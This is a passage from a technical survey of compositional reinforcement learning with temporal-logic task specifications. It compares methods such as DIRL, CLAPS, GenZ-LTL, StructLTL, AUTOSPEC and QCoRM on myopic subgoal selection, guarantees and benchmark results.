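Like DIRL, A-AVI trains options from states the robot actually reaches. But it returns to every region in each round, so unlike DIRL it can revise early estimates. A-AVI has no guarantee. A version that stopped after one round did poorly, with the robot often getting stuck against walls at the edges of regions, where it had rarely practised.

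The same experiments give more direct evidence of wrong choices than the DIRL results do. The team gave SPECTRL a choice between two sequences of subgoals leading to the goal. It sometimes chose the wrong one, which lowered its success rate. The team attribute these mistakes to SPECTRL's greedy way of choosing but don't report how often it made them.

Another experiment tested whether a planner could reuse existing skills (options) after the building changed. An obstacle in the middle of the nine-room building made one option on the old route lead to a collision. R-AVI found another route using the existing options, and needed only a few samples to re-estimate the results of each option.

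### Proving how well each step works

CLAPS, the method in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replaces estimates such as success rates and averages with proven lower bounds. It uses the same abstract graph as DIRL, but learns a certificate as well as a policy for each edge.

The certificate is a function $V$ that gives every state a number, which can be thought of as a danger score. It has to satisfy these conditions:

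- $V$ is never negative, and it is at most 1 wherever the robot can start;
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, for some $\lambda$ above 1;
- until the robot reaches the target, $V$ falls on average by a fixed percentage at each step, wherever it is at most $\lambda$;
- outside the target, $V$ stays above some small positive number.

A quantity that starts at 1 or less and falls on average ever reaches $\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$. The robot therefore enters an unsafe state with probability at most $1/\lambda$. It also can't wander forever, because $V$ would have to keep falling and can't go below the small positive number. So it reaches the target safely with probability at least $1-1/\lambda$, or 99% for $\lambda = 100$. The team proved a tighter bound that also uses the minimum number of steps the robot would need to reach an unsafe state, which raises the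 99% to about 99.9% in their example.

These bounds hold from every state in the starting region, so an edge's bound doesn't depend on the route taken to it. CLAPS can therefore multiply the bounds along a path without measuring where the robot arrives, and it avoids the difficulty that keeps DIRL from finding the best path. For each vertex in turn, CLAPS keeps the route with the highest proven probability. It ignores vertices whose probability is already below what the designer requires for the whole task.

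In the noisy nine-room building mentioned earlier, the final path had three edges, with proven lower bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5% on their success probabilities. Multiplying these bounds gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole task. The real success rate is probably much higher, since the robot stayed out of unsafe areas in every plotted run. The bounds are low because each must hold for the worst starting state, and multiplying them lowers the total further.

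CLAPS may also reject a good route because it can't prove that the route is good. The team allowed four hours for each edge, and the simplest route, through the bottom-right room, failed verification. If too many edges fail, CLAPS returns no policy at all. The method also needs the equations of the robot's motion and the distribution of the noise, whereas the other methods described so far learn from samples.

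### Planning with a model written by hand

In symbolic planning, a designer who knows something about the environment gives the planner a list of the available actions, with their preconditions and effects. For instance, "deliver coffee" requires the robot to have coffee and results in the office having it. A standard planning program then finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a plan into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for completing it. They leave the order of actions open where it doesn't matter. An upper-level learner then chooses among the pretrained options that advance the plan.

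Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on new tasks in an office and in a grid world based on the game Minecraft. Following a fixed sequence exactly worked immediately but soon stopped improving, because the best order depends on where the robot starts. Learners with an unrestricted choice of options needed up to ten times as much training to match the fixed sequence. The learner with a restricted choice did best overall. They also report reaching near-optimal results much sooner than standard methods and successfully reusing skills across tasks.

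These results depend on an adequate model, which the team assumes. If the designer of the running example wrongly lists "go from E to C" as an ordinary action, the planner has two plans of equal length and may pick the one through E. Leaving the order of actions open doesn't help, because the plan still contains E and not X. The restriction prevents the robot from trying the option for X, and the plan doesn't change however often the robot fails at E.

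Other methods let the learner's experience influence the planning. *SAGE* (Chester, Dann and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier systems, PEORL and SDRL, that learn how much reward each option brings and pass this to the planner, which can then avoid actions that the learner can't carry out reliably. Both systems assume that every attempt starts from the same state and consists of a single plan.

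SAGE is meant for models that are useful only over a medium range. A street map, for example, can show a taxi driver the way to a passenger, but not how to steer or where passengers will appear later. Chester and colleagues call the model, not the learner, "myopic". SAGE therefore has three levels. A learned controller at the top sets a goal, such as collecting a certain passenger. A symbolic planner works out the steps, and a second learned controller carries them out. If a step takes too long, SAGE abandons the plan and the top level sets another goal.

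The top level can learn from such failures, but the planner's model stays the same. If the planner keeps sending the robot to C by way of E, the top level may learn to set X as a goal before C. It can't correct the model's error about E, so the planner may make the same mistake in another task. Chester and colleagues found that SAGE learned more efficiently than its competitors in a small taxi world and stayed close to optimal in larger ones. Removing the planner made it much less effective on a complex crafting task.

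The following table compares these methods with DIRL.

| Method | Source of the upper level's information | Do the learner's results change the plan? | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Success rates, measured from where the robot arrives | Yes, but it processes each vertex once | Lower bound for the chosen path | May miss the best path |
| HRM | Rewards found by trial and error | Yes, throughout training | None that the policy is optimal | Options ignore what comes after them |
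| LSTS | Recent returns on each subtask | Yes, they decide what to practise | Success above a chosen threshold | Keeps the first adequate route |
| LOF | Learned cost of each option, with the automaton | Yes, through the learned costs | Optimal if options always arrive and subgoals are single states | Loses optimality when subgoals are regions |
| R-AVI | Best and worst results over each region | Yes, through the ranges | Limited loss if states in a region behave alike | Over-cautious, and exact ranges are hard to compute |
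| A-AVI | Average results from states the robot visits | Yes, in every round | None | Depends on well-chosen regions |
| CLAPS | Proofs based on known equations of motion | Yes, through the proven bounds | Proven lower bound for the whole task | Loose bounds, and sometimes no policy |
| Illanes and colleagues' plans | A model written by hand | No, learning only affects choices within the plan | None if the model is wrong | Can force the robot to follow an impossible plan |
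| SAGE | A partial model written by hand, with learned goals | The goals change, but the model does not | None | The planner can repeat its mistakes |

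## Does completing one subgoal at a time bring the myopia back?

A planner can send the robot to X instead of E, but the policy that takes it there is usually trained only to reach X. If some ways of entering X make it impossible to continue to C, this training doesn't discourage them, so the robot can fail even when it follows the right sequence of subgoals.

Suppose a glass wall divides X into a northern and a southern half, and only the northern half has a door to C. The robot succeeds on 95% of its attempts to enter the southern half and 80% of its attempts to enter the northern half. Once inside, it can't change sides. A policy trained to reach X learns to use the southern entrance, so the robot never gets to C.

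To state the mismatch exactly, let $s_g$ be the state in which the robot arrives at subgoal $g$, and let $W(s_g)$ be its chance of completing the rest of the task from there. A policy trained on one subgoal maximises the probability of reaching $g$. The whole task requires it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the robot reaches } g\}\cdot W(s_g)\big].$$

The two objectives agree if $W$ is the same wherever the robot might arrive, but here $W$ is 0 in the southern half and, say, 0.95 in the northern half. The southern entrance therefore gives a 0% chance of completing the task, and the northern one gives $0.8 \times 0.95$, or 76%.

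*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri et al., 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent enters a room to complete one subgoal and the room locks behind it. DIRL's edge policies have the same myopia, and so do HRM's options, which learn to finish as fast as possible. DIRL is also limited to one plan per region.

A designer who knows the task and notices the glass wall can solve the problem by making the two halves of X separate subgoals. This approach is impractical for a robot that must carry out tasks nobody has written yet. The northern half is the right one to reach if C comes next, but another task may need the southern half.

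### Training one policy for many tasks

DIRL trains its policies for one specification, and a new specification generally requires more training. Several groups have instead tried to train a single policy that can carry out new LTL formulas without further training, which is called zero-shot generalisation. The aim is still to maximise the satisfaction probability, but averaged over a range of tasks. The policy takes a description of the task as input, and the methods differ in how much of the task that description covers.

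Most of them first translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a kind of task automaton that can also handle endless tasks, such as patrolling. It accepts a run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A search program can then list the routes through the automaton that lead to acceptance.

*DEEPLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) calls a method myopic if it completes subtasks independently. In the paper's example, a robot has to visit a blue zone and then a green one. A myopic robot goes to a blue zone that is convenient now, even if another blue zone is on the way to a green one. Here the mistake only wastes time, but in other cases it can make the task impossible.

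The table gives each method's input to the policy at the start of the running example, "X or E, then C, avoiding O".

| Method | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | "X" or "E", whichever the planner has chosen |
| GenZ-LTL | "Reach X, avoid O" or "reach E, avoid O" |
| LTL2Action | The tree of the whole formula |
| DeepLTL | "Reach X or E, then C, avoiding O at both steps" |
| SemLTL | Numbers that summarise how each region would advance the task and what matters afterwards |
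| StructLTL | "Reach X, then C, avoiding O at both steps", or the same with E |

GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL give the policy one subgoal at a time. The other four use full-task conditioning, in which the policy's input describes the whole remaining task.

GCRL-LTL, which Qiu, Mao and Zhu introduced in 2023, plans over the whole task. According to *Jaxolotl*, by Jackermeier and colleagues, a policy first learns to reach single regions chosen at random. A second network then learns to estimate the value of switching to a new region from states on the way to another. Given a formula, the program scores each route through the automaton by summing the negative logarithms of these values, much as DIRL sums edge weights. The robot then heads for the first subgoal on the best route, but the policy receives only that subgoal's name.

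GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, doesn't compare whole routes. It collects the possible next subgoals and picks the subgoal $\sigma$ with the highest

$$V_r(s,\sigma) - \lambda(s,\sigma)\,V_h(s,\sigma),$$

where $V_r$ is the value of reaching it, $V_h$ estimates the worst violation of the safety condition on the way, and $\lambda$ sets how much that violation counts. In the running example, E is closer than X and has a clear path, so GenZ-LTL would go to E. The paper acknowledges that the method is myopic and that its greedy choices can make it miss a solution that exists.

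LTL2Action applies a neural network to the formula's syntax tree. The network passes information from the leaves to the root for a fixed number of rounds, so the designer has to allow enough rounds for the deepest formula. The method updates the formula using the LTL progression described earlier. The policy earns its reward when the task is complete, so the method can't handle tasks that never end.

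DeepLTL describes a route as a sequence of pairs,

$$\big((A_1^+, A_1^-),\ (A_2^+, A_2^-),\ \dots\big),$$

where $A_i^+$ lists the events that complete step $i$ and $A_i^-$ lists the events to avoid during it. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, works from the last step back to the current one. When several routes exist, DeepLTL picks the one whose full sequence has the highest learned value. If a robot may go to green or yellow but must never touch blue, it can therefore choose yellow when blue zones make green risky.

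StructLTL (Jackermeier et al., 2026) uses similar sequences but writes each step as a short Boolean formula. For example, with four possible events a, b, c and d, "a and not c" replaces a list of four combinations. The policy can then use what it has learned about a and b separately when a task requires both at once. An attention mechanism combines the descriptions of the current and later steps, weighted by their relevance. It subtracts $m(i-1)$ from the score of step $i$, so nearby steps usually count for more. With $m = 0.5$, a step four places ahead gets about 14% of the weight of the current one if their scores are otherwise equal.

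StructLTL's reward also covers the whole sequence of subgoals. The policy receives 1 for completing all of them, −1 for a violation, and nothing for completing only the first. A convenient way of reaching the first subgoal therefore has no value if it blocks the second.

StructLTL and DeepLTL also treat "X or E" differently. Reaching either region leads to the same automaton state, so DeepLTL puts both in a single step and leaves the choice to the policy. StructLTL makes a separate sequence for each region and compares the sequences' values.

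Duo Xu and Faramarz Fekri (2024) instead use options that depend on future subgoals. Their implicit planning adds an upper level that picks the next subtask and estimates the return from the rest of the task. The lower-level policy uses this estimate while carrying out the subtask. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) describe this method as non-myopic but limited to a small fragment of LTL.

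### The conveyor-belt tests

Abate and colleagues designed a small test that no policy can pass reliably if it is given only the current subgoal. An agent has to pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, depending on the task. There are parcels in two rooms, but one room has the hammer and the other has the wrench. The agent enters a room on a one-way conveyor belt and can't come back.

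The first subgoal is "parcel" in both versions of the task, so a policy that receives only this subgoal has to behave the same way in both. Let $q$ be the probability that it chooses the hammer room. If the two versions are equally common, its success rate is at most

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12.$$

More training can't raise this limit, because the missing information is not in the policy's input.

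SemLTL, Abate and colleagues' method, labels each automaton state with the formula that still has to be satisfied and turns the label into numbers. One set of numbers uses "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. To calculate it, the program treats each main part of the formula as a true-or-false variable and finds the share of combinations that make the whole formula true.

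In the task "visit red, and eventually stay in yellow forever", both parts have to hold. This happens in one of the four combinations of true and false, so the task's trueness is 0.25. After the robot visits red, only the second part remains and trueness rises to 0.5. Visiting red therefore scores +0.25, while a first visit to yellow scores 0.

These scores describe only immediate progress. In the parcel task, they favour the parcel whether a hammer or a wrench comes next. SemLTL therefore adds a second set of numbers. For each pair of events, these show how often the second event appears among the remaining ways to finish once the first has happened. The policy can then account for the wrench before it picks up the parcel. SemLTL quickly learned the best policy with both sets, but reached only 50% without the second set.

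The *Jaxolotl* benchmark, published in September 2026, includes a longer version of this test. Jackermeier and colleagues implemented all six methods in one code base, trained ten policies for each method from different random starting points, and ran each policy 512 times on each task. The agent enters one of two belts at the first step and has to visit $k$ places in order. The first $k-1$ places are on both belts. The last place is equally likely to be $a$, at the end of one belt, or $b$, at the end of the other.

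When $k = 1$, the only subgoal is $a$ or $b$, so the policy can tell from it which belt to take. Once $k$ exceeded 1, the success rates of GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL fell to 50%. The four methods that condition on the full task generally kept high success rates up to $k = 32$, where the first choice depends on a subgoal 31 places later.

GCRL-LTL's failure is the more informative of the two because its planner plans over the complete sequence. But the planner can only choose the next place to visit, and both belts lead there. Better planning over subgoals wouldn't help unless the belts were separate subgoals too.

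### When entering one region removes another

The conveyor agent makes its important choice at the first step and observes only its position. Jackermeier and colleagues created a harder environment for the StructLTL paper, in which a simulated robot uses distance sensors to steer between coloured zones. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the run. If a task requires visiting green, the robot must therefore avoid purple until it has done so, even if the formula doesn't include this constraint.

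In the *Jaxolotl* comparison, Jackermeier and colleagues measured average success on ten finite tasks in this environment and ten in the ordinary version, where zones don't disappear.

| Method | Ordinary zones | Purple removes green |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 95% | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | 100% | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | 83% | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | 43% | 44.2% |

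The two columns cover different tasks, so the gap between their scores is only a rough measure of myopia. Still, the two subgoal methods have the largest gaps, at 30 and 26 percentage points. LTL2Action does badly in both environments, so its low score in the right column probably has little to do with disappearing zones.

An average of 70% also hides a large difference between tasks. GenZ-LTL succeeded on 92% to 100% of runs in five of the eight finite tasks in the StructLTL paper (Jackermeier et al.). In the other three, where the robot can ruin the run by going to purple too early, it succeeded on only 49%, 65% and 51%.

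They also tested four tasks that need this kind of foresight. The last column shows the calculated result for a robot that chooses with equal probability whenever purple is one of two possible next subgoals.

| Task | StructLTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and green, in either order | 95% | 90% | 51% | 50% |
| Purple or red, then green | 95% | 77% | 49% | 50% |
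| Yellow before any red, then green, with purple at some point | 84% | 58% | 25% | 25% |
| Red, yellow, then green without touching red again, with purple at some point | 81% | 47% | 13% | 12.5% |

GenZ-LTL's results match random choice almost exactly. The zones are in random positions, so purple is often the more convenient next subgoal, and nothing in GenZ-LTL makes it postpone purple. In the last task, the robot has to choose a subgoal other than purple three times in a row, which random choice does only one time in eight.

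"Purple or red, then green" has the same form as the running example, with purple as E, red as X and green as C. StructLTL usually goes to red, and GenZ-LTL goes to purple about half the time. DeepLTL's result is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

A designer could help GenZ-LTL by adding "stay out of purple until you have visited green" to the formula. The first subgoal would then include avoiding purple. But the designer would have to know that purple removes green.

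The most direct evidence that later subgoals help comes from a version of StructLTL that receives only the first step of its sequence. It learned quickly but levelled off lower than a version with a recurrent network in place of attention, and the full method did best. Because this comparison changes the policy's input within one method, it separates the effect of later subgoals from most other differences between StructLTL and GenZ-LTL.

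Jackermeier and Abate helped design three of the six benchmarked methods and the environments that test for myopia. They checked their versions of all six against earlier results, and success rates differed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The 50% limit on the conveyor follows from the information available to the policy, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone implemented the subgoal methods. The exact ranking in the coloured zones might differ on other tasks.

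### Having the whole task as input does not guarantee foresight

SemLTL receives a summary of the whole task, but it scored about the same as the subgoal methods when purple removed green. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that conditioning a policy on the full task is not enough to ensure that it avoids myopic behaviour, because the policy still has to learn to use the information.

The robot needs to learn that green matters later, that purple makes green disappear, and that it should steer around purple now. SemLTL's input helps only with the first. The other two are facts about the environment, which the policy can learn only from failed runs. The policy has to connect a later subgoal with one choice between two belts on the simple conveyor, but with hundreds of small steering movements in the coloured zones.

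SemLTL's shortfall may be partly due to other causes, since it also did worse than most of the other methods with ordinary zones. Its gap between the two environments is about 15 points, roughly half of GenZ-LTL's. This would fit a policy that uses the information some of the time.

The original conveyor environment shows how learning can fail even when the input is sufficient. The agent first has to find the belts in a starting room. After taking one, it has to find each place in the new room and visit all $k$ in order before it gets any reward. All the methods with full-task conditioning got much worse as $k$ grew, and policies from the same method ended up in one of three conditions:

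- some learned the task and succeeded every time;
- some always went to the same room, whatever the last subgoal was;
- some never learned to earn a reward, and might stay in the starting room throughout.

As $k$ grew, more policies fell into the second group and then the third. A policy in the second group has the full instruction but behaves as if it had only the first subgoal. It earns a reward about half the time, and to do better it would have to discover that the last subgoal determines the right room. As in the earlier problem, an easy reward keeps the learner from finding a better one. Gradually lengthening the tasks didn't help, because many policies failed to learn even the initial one-step tasks.

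Full-task conditioning also does not remove the myopia caused by discounting. Jackermeier and Abate discount the reward at every step because they want the robot to finish quickly, and they accept that this may slightly lower its probability of success. In the *Jaxolotl* benchmark, the discount factor for a grid world of letters is 0.94, which gives an effective look-ahead of about 17 steps in runs of up to 75. For the coloured zones it is 0.998, which gives about 500 steps in runs of up to 1,000.

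### The case for one subgoal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* argues that policies conditioned on whole sequences have trouble with sequences unlike those in training. For example, a policy trained on two-step sequences may fail on a ten-step one. GenZ-LTL avoids this by treating a ten-step task as ten familiar subgoals in a row.

The paper's experiments support this argument. In the letter world, average success rates fell from 87% on one set of tasks to 76% on a more complex set for DeepLTL, and from 98% to 95% for GenZ-LTL. In the coloured zones, a method that encodes whole automata fell from 94% to 70%, while GenZ-LTL stayed at 98% or above. GenZ-LTL also kept a high success rate on chains of up to 12 subgoals.

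However, full-task policies can sometimes handle long sequences. Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two steps and tested it on formulas up to 12 steps deep. It kept high success rates and outperformed the baselines.

The second argument concerns safety. Most of these methods punish a violation with a negative reward, which the learner can trade against speed. Suppose a safe route to the subgoal takes 40 steps. A shorter route takes 20 steps but has a 5% chance of hitting a forbidden zone at step 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a violation, the safe route is worth 0.67 and the risky one

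$$0.95 \times 0.99^{20} - 0.05 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.73.$$

The learner therefore prefers the risky route. GenZ-LTL treats safety as a constraint instead. During training, it learns a separate penalty weight for each situation, so the weight can rise where violations are likely.

The difference was largest on tasks with no end. On three such tasks in the coloured zones, GenZ-LTL violated the safety condition on 7%, 3% and 3% of runs, compared with 39%, 38% and 13% for DeepLTL. But the constraint covers only what the formula currently forbids, so it doesn't stop the robot from entering purple too early when the formula allows or requires purple. A constraint could in principle also be combined with full-task conditioning, but none of the six benchmarked methods does this.

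Myopia doesn't always make a robot slow. On five of the eight finite tasks in the StructLTL paper, where foresight mattered less, GenZ-LTL's successful runs were about 3% to 20% shorter than StructLTL's. Taking a slightly worse route can lengthen a run less than steering badly does.

### How much of the advantage comes from the observations?

GenZ-LTL also uses observation reduction, which the designer has to write for each environment. In the coloured-zones environment, the robot normally gets a separate set of distance readings for every colour. Observation reduction keeps the readings for the colour the robot has to reach and merges those for all the colours it has to avoid. "Reach red, avoid blue" and "reach green, avoid yellow" then become the same task for the policy, so training on one also improves the other.

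Jackermeier and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL with and without this technique. The success rates below are from their general suites of finite tasks, which don't specifically test for myopia.

| Environment | GenZ-LTL, reduced observations | GenZ-LTL, full observations | StructLTL, full observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on a grid | 99% | 93% | 90% |
| Coloured zones | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Robot arm touching coloured spheres | 100% | 45% | 94% |
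| Warehouse with crates and vases | not applicable | 84% | 96% |

With reduced observations, GenZ-LTL came first in six of the ten general suites, including those for tasks with no end, and StructLTL came first in the other four. With full observations, GenZ-LTL slightly outperformed StructLTL in the two simpler environments but was well behind on the arm and in the warehouse. Working on one subgoal at a time therefore helps a little in simple settings, and most of GenZ-LTL's lead on the arm comes from the designer's knowledge of the sensors.

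That knowledge isn't always available. Observation reduction requires a matching set of readings for each region and a sensible way to merge them. The warehouse has no such readings for carrying a crate or standing in a doorway. The simple conveyor doesn't either, because the agent observes only its position.

Reduced observations can also hide the danger. If the current subgoal is red and the formula doesn't forbid purple, the policy gets no readings for purple zones and may drive through one by accident. Restoring the readings doesn't fix the myopia, though. GenZ-LTL had scored between 49% and 65% on three tasks when purple removed green. With full observations, it scored between 50% and 59% on the same tasks.

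The advantage of reduced observations grows with the number of regions. If a subgoal consists of one region to reach and any selection of the others to avoid, $n$ separate regions give $n2^{n-1}$ possible subgoals, which is 1,024 for eight regions and 11,264 for eleven. There are about 1 million possible sequences of two such subgoals for eight regions and 127 million for eleven.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested this by adding colours to the robot-arm environment during training while keeping the test tasks the same. GenZ-LTL with reduced observations was unaffected, and every other method got worse. StructLTL was the best of the others up to nine colours and then declined sharply. GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL with full observations had lost most of their success by eleven colours, so ignoring later subgoals doesn't by itself make a method scale. These policies still have to learn which sensor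 readings belong to which colour.

PlatoLTL (Cloete and colleagues, 2026) addresses the scaling problem by using predicates with parameters in the specification language. A designer might write "in a zone of colour $c$" and describe $c$ by numbers, instead of using a separate symbol for each colour. The policy can then apply what it learned from some colours to others. The benchmark did not include PlatoLTL, and none of the six methods it did include could both reason about later subgoals and scale to many regions without observations designed for the environment.

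## What does the approach need from the specification and the environment?

Planning over a specification helps only if the specification has several steps. Jothimurugan and colleagues say in their *Communications of the ACM* article that the method adds little when the whole task is to reach one region that is hard to get to or requires complex manoeuvres. The abstract graph for such a task, "achieve C", has two vertices and one edge, so DIRL trains one policy with one shaped reward, as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

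Suppose that in the nine-room building a single policy trained to go from A to C succeeds on 20% of runs, because the reward for closeness to C keeps driving it into walls. A designer who suspects that the route passes through one of the corners can write "(achieve X or achieve E); achieve C" instead. This replaces the one hard edge with four easier ones, and the planner can compare a 76% chance of success through X with zero through E. Any run that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies "achieve C", so the robot is still doing the original task.

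The planner has a choice here because X and E are on separate paths in the graph. A single waypoint W between A and C would also give the robot two easier subtasks, but the planner would still have only one path.

### Repairing a coarse specification

Designers often write specifications that are correct but too coarse to learn from. For example, a subgoal region may include a trap, or one edge may cover a journey that needs several steps. Fixing this by hand is laborious and must be repeated for each domain, as Ambadkar notes in a 2026 thesis summary. AUTOSPEC, the refinement program of Ambadkar and colleagues, automates the fix using the robot's own runs.

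AUTOSPEC works alongside a method such as DIRL. When the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AUTOSPEC records some of the policy's runs and tries four procedures in a fixed order, from small changes to large ones. After each change, it retrains the policy for that edge to see whether the success rate has improved. Several of the procedures use a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a given set of points.

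| Procedure | Change to the graph | Why the original task still holds |
|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine | Shrinks the target region to the convex hull of the states where runs entered it, and forbids the convex hull of the last few states before runs became unsafe | The new target lies inside the old one, and the robot still avoids everything it had to avoid before |
| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs | The robot makes the same journey under the same safety condition, with a stop on the way |
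| PastRefine | Separates the starting states of successful and failed runs with a flat boundary, and starts the edge from the successful side | The new starting region lies inside the old one |
| OrRefine | Adds an edge to another region that already leads to the same target | The whole detour obeys the original edge's safety condition, so it is a longer way of doing the same subtask |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that each procedure is sound, meaning that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. They also point out that no program can be both sound and complete, because it is undecidable in general whether a policy meets even a simple reachability requirement. AUTOSPEC may therefore miss a useful refinement even when one exists.

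PastRefine needs the first policy to succeed on some attempts, because it looks for the boundary between successes and failures. It can repair the problem with the glass wall in X, where only the northern half has a door to C. Suppose one arrival in five is in the northern half, and the robot gets from there to C 95% of the time. The edge from X to C then succeeds on only 19% of attempts. PastRefine finds the boundary and makes the northern half a subgoal. If the robot can reach that half on 80% of attempts, it completes the task 76% of the time. But if the first policy always enters the southern half, every attempt fails and PastRefine can't find the boundary.

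AddRefine can also change which route the planner prefers. Suppose the robot gets through the doorway from E to C half the time, while the journey from X to C is so long that a single policy completes it on only 20% of attempts. The route through E succeeds on 48% of runs and the route through X on 16%. If a waypoint splits the long journey into two parts that each succeed 95% of the time, the route through X rises to 72% and the planner switches to it.

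However, AddRefine adds only one waypoint at a time. If both X and E have good doors to C, and the specification is just "achieve C", half of the successful runs might have their midpoints in X and half in E. The convex hull of those midpoints stretches diagonally across the building, including rooms that no successful run passed through. Two separate waypoints would let the planner choose between the two routes, but AddRefine doesn't create them, and OrRefine can't either, because it uses only regions already in the graph.

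### How well did the refinements work?

Ambadkar and colleagues built a separate test in the nine-room building for each type of failure. They repeated every experiment five times and estimated each edge's success rate from 1,000 runs.

| Problem | Refinement | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | SeqRefine, target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | SeqRefine, safety | 30% | 75% |
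| The journey is too long for one policy | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points have no route to the goal | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, the robot was allowed to reach the goal through either of two regions, but the first had no usable route onward. OrRefine added an edge from the first region to the second, which gave the robot another way to finish. In the running example, it would add an edge from E to X, which allows the walk back considered earlier. DIRL already does better by going to X directly, so OrRefine is more useful when the other region is hard to reach from the start.

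The PastRefine result may overstate the benefit. A robot can learn to enter an intermediate region at a better spot, but it can't choose where the whole task begins. If half of the starting points have no route to the goal and the robot succeeds on 80% of runs from the others, its overall success rate is 40%. Excluding those with no route raises the measured rate to 80% without making the robot better at the original task.

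The algorithm as written keeps a refinement only if it raises the edge's success rate above a threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues set this threshold to 99% so that even small improvements would be visible. None of the results in the table reaches 99%, so the experiments apparently also kept refinements that fell short of the threshold.

In the 100-room building with a fixed layout, AUTOSPEC raised DIRL's success rate from nearly zero to about 60%. It shrank one target region, narrowed the starting region of a later edge, and added a detour where a direct path failed. On random layouts, the main text gives a final success rate of about 60%, but the appendix gives about 50%. The main text also says refinement raised the success rates of critical edges from below 20% to above 90%, whereas the appendix gives 50–70% for the bottleneck out of the central region. A route can't succeed more often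 than its least reliable edge, so the lower figures are more consistent with each other.

Refinement and planning also worked together in the random layouts. In some buildings, the route through one of the last two regions stayed blocked even after refinement, with a success rate below 5%, so the search switched to the other region, where the refined edge succeeded on more than 78% of attempts. The extra computation was modest. DIRL took about 240 seconds to train its eight edges, and AUTOSPEC took about 390 seconds because it trained four to seven more.

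Ambadkar and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a red region and then a green one, with a wall in the way that the arm couldn't sense. AUTOSPEC removed the part of the red region behind the wall, then kept only the remaining positions from which the arm could reach the green region. The glass wall creates the same mismatch between one subgoal and the next.

### Tasks that can be done in any order

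A specification can also have too much structure. If a robot has to visit $N$ places in any order, the task automaton needs $2^N$ states, one for each set of places already visited. There are $N!$ possible orders, and SPECTRL has no operator for "in any order", so the designer has to spell out the alternatives, such as "(X, then E) or (E, then X)".

The abstract graph grows even faster than the automaton because each vertex also records the robot's location. The last two columns below compare the number of edges in such a graph, $N(N-1)2^{N-2}+N$, with the number of different journeys between places, which is $N^2$ including those from the start.

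| Places | Automaton states | Possible orders | Edges in the graph | Different journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 165 | 25 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 3,592 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 23,050 | 100 |

DIRL trains a separate policy for each edge it explores, even if the robot has already learned the same journey at another stage of the task. With eight places and a budget of a million steps, it would have fewer than 300 steps per edge if it trained all of them.

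*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses coupled reward machines for tasks whose subtasks can be done in any order. Each machine state has an agenda, a list of the subtasks still to do. The method splits a state with several subtasks on its agenda into coupled states, one for each subtask, and treats the agent as being in all of them at once. For example, if the subtasks are to reach different boxes, one step towards a box can update what the agent has learned about reaching every remaining box.

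The learning algorithm, QCoRM, trains one policy per subtask, so the number of policies grows in proportion to $N$. To choose the order of subtasks, it keeps a running estimate of the number of steps from each coupled state to the end of the task. In an example with two boxes, finishing takes 12 steps if the agent collects box 1 first and 10 if it collects box 2 first, so it starts with box 2. The table of estimates can still grow exponentially, but each entry is a single number instead of a whole policy.

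Learning the subtasks separately could bring back the myopia of the previous section, for instance when the agent has to touch several moving balls. QCoRM counters this by changing the reward $R$ for completing a subtask. When ordinary steps carry no reward, the rule is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta = 0 \\ \gamma^{\delta+1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the larger of two differences. One is how much faster the agent completed this subtask than it does in the best complete run so far. The other is how much longer the present run took than that best run.

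Suppose the best run takes 30 steps and reaches the first ball after 12. Another run reaches the ball after 8 steps but takes 36 in total, so $\delta$ is 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fixed reward of 1 for each ball, the discounted value of reaching the first ball would be $0.9^7$, or 0.48, in the second run and $0.9^{11}$, or 0.31, in the best run. Under QCoRM's rule, the second run's reward for the ball falls to 0.48, so its discounted value is 0.23, which is lower than the best run's.

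Levina and colleagues compared QCoRM with DIRL and several reward-machine methods in four environments. They gave each method up to a million steps and reported the median of ten runs.

| Task | QCoRM | DIRL | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver 2 boxes | Optimal | Suboptimal | Fastest to converge |
| Deliver 8 boxes | Optimal | Fails | Fails |
| Take coffee to 3 offices | Converges | Converges | Suboptimal |
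| Take coffee to 6 offices | Converges | Fails | Suboptimal |
| Touch 3 or 5 moving balls | Fastest to converge | Suboptimal | Suboptimal |
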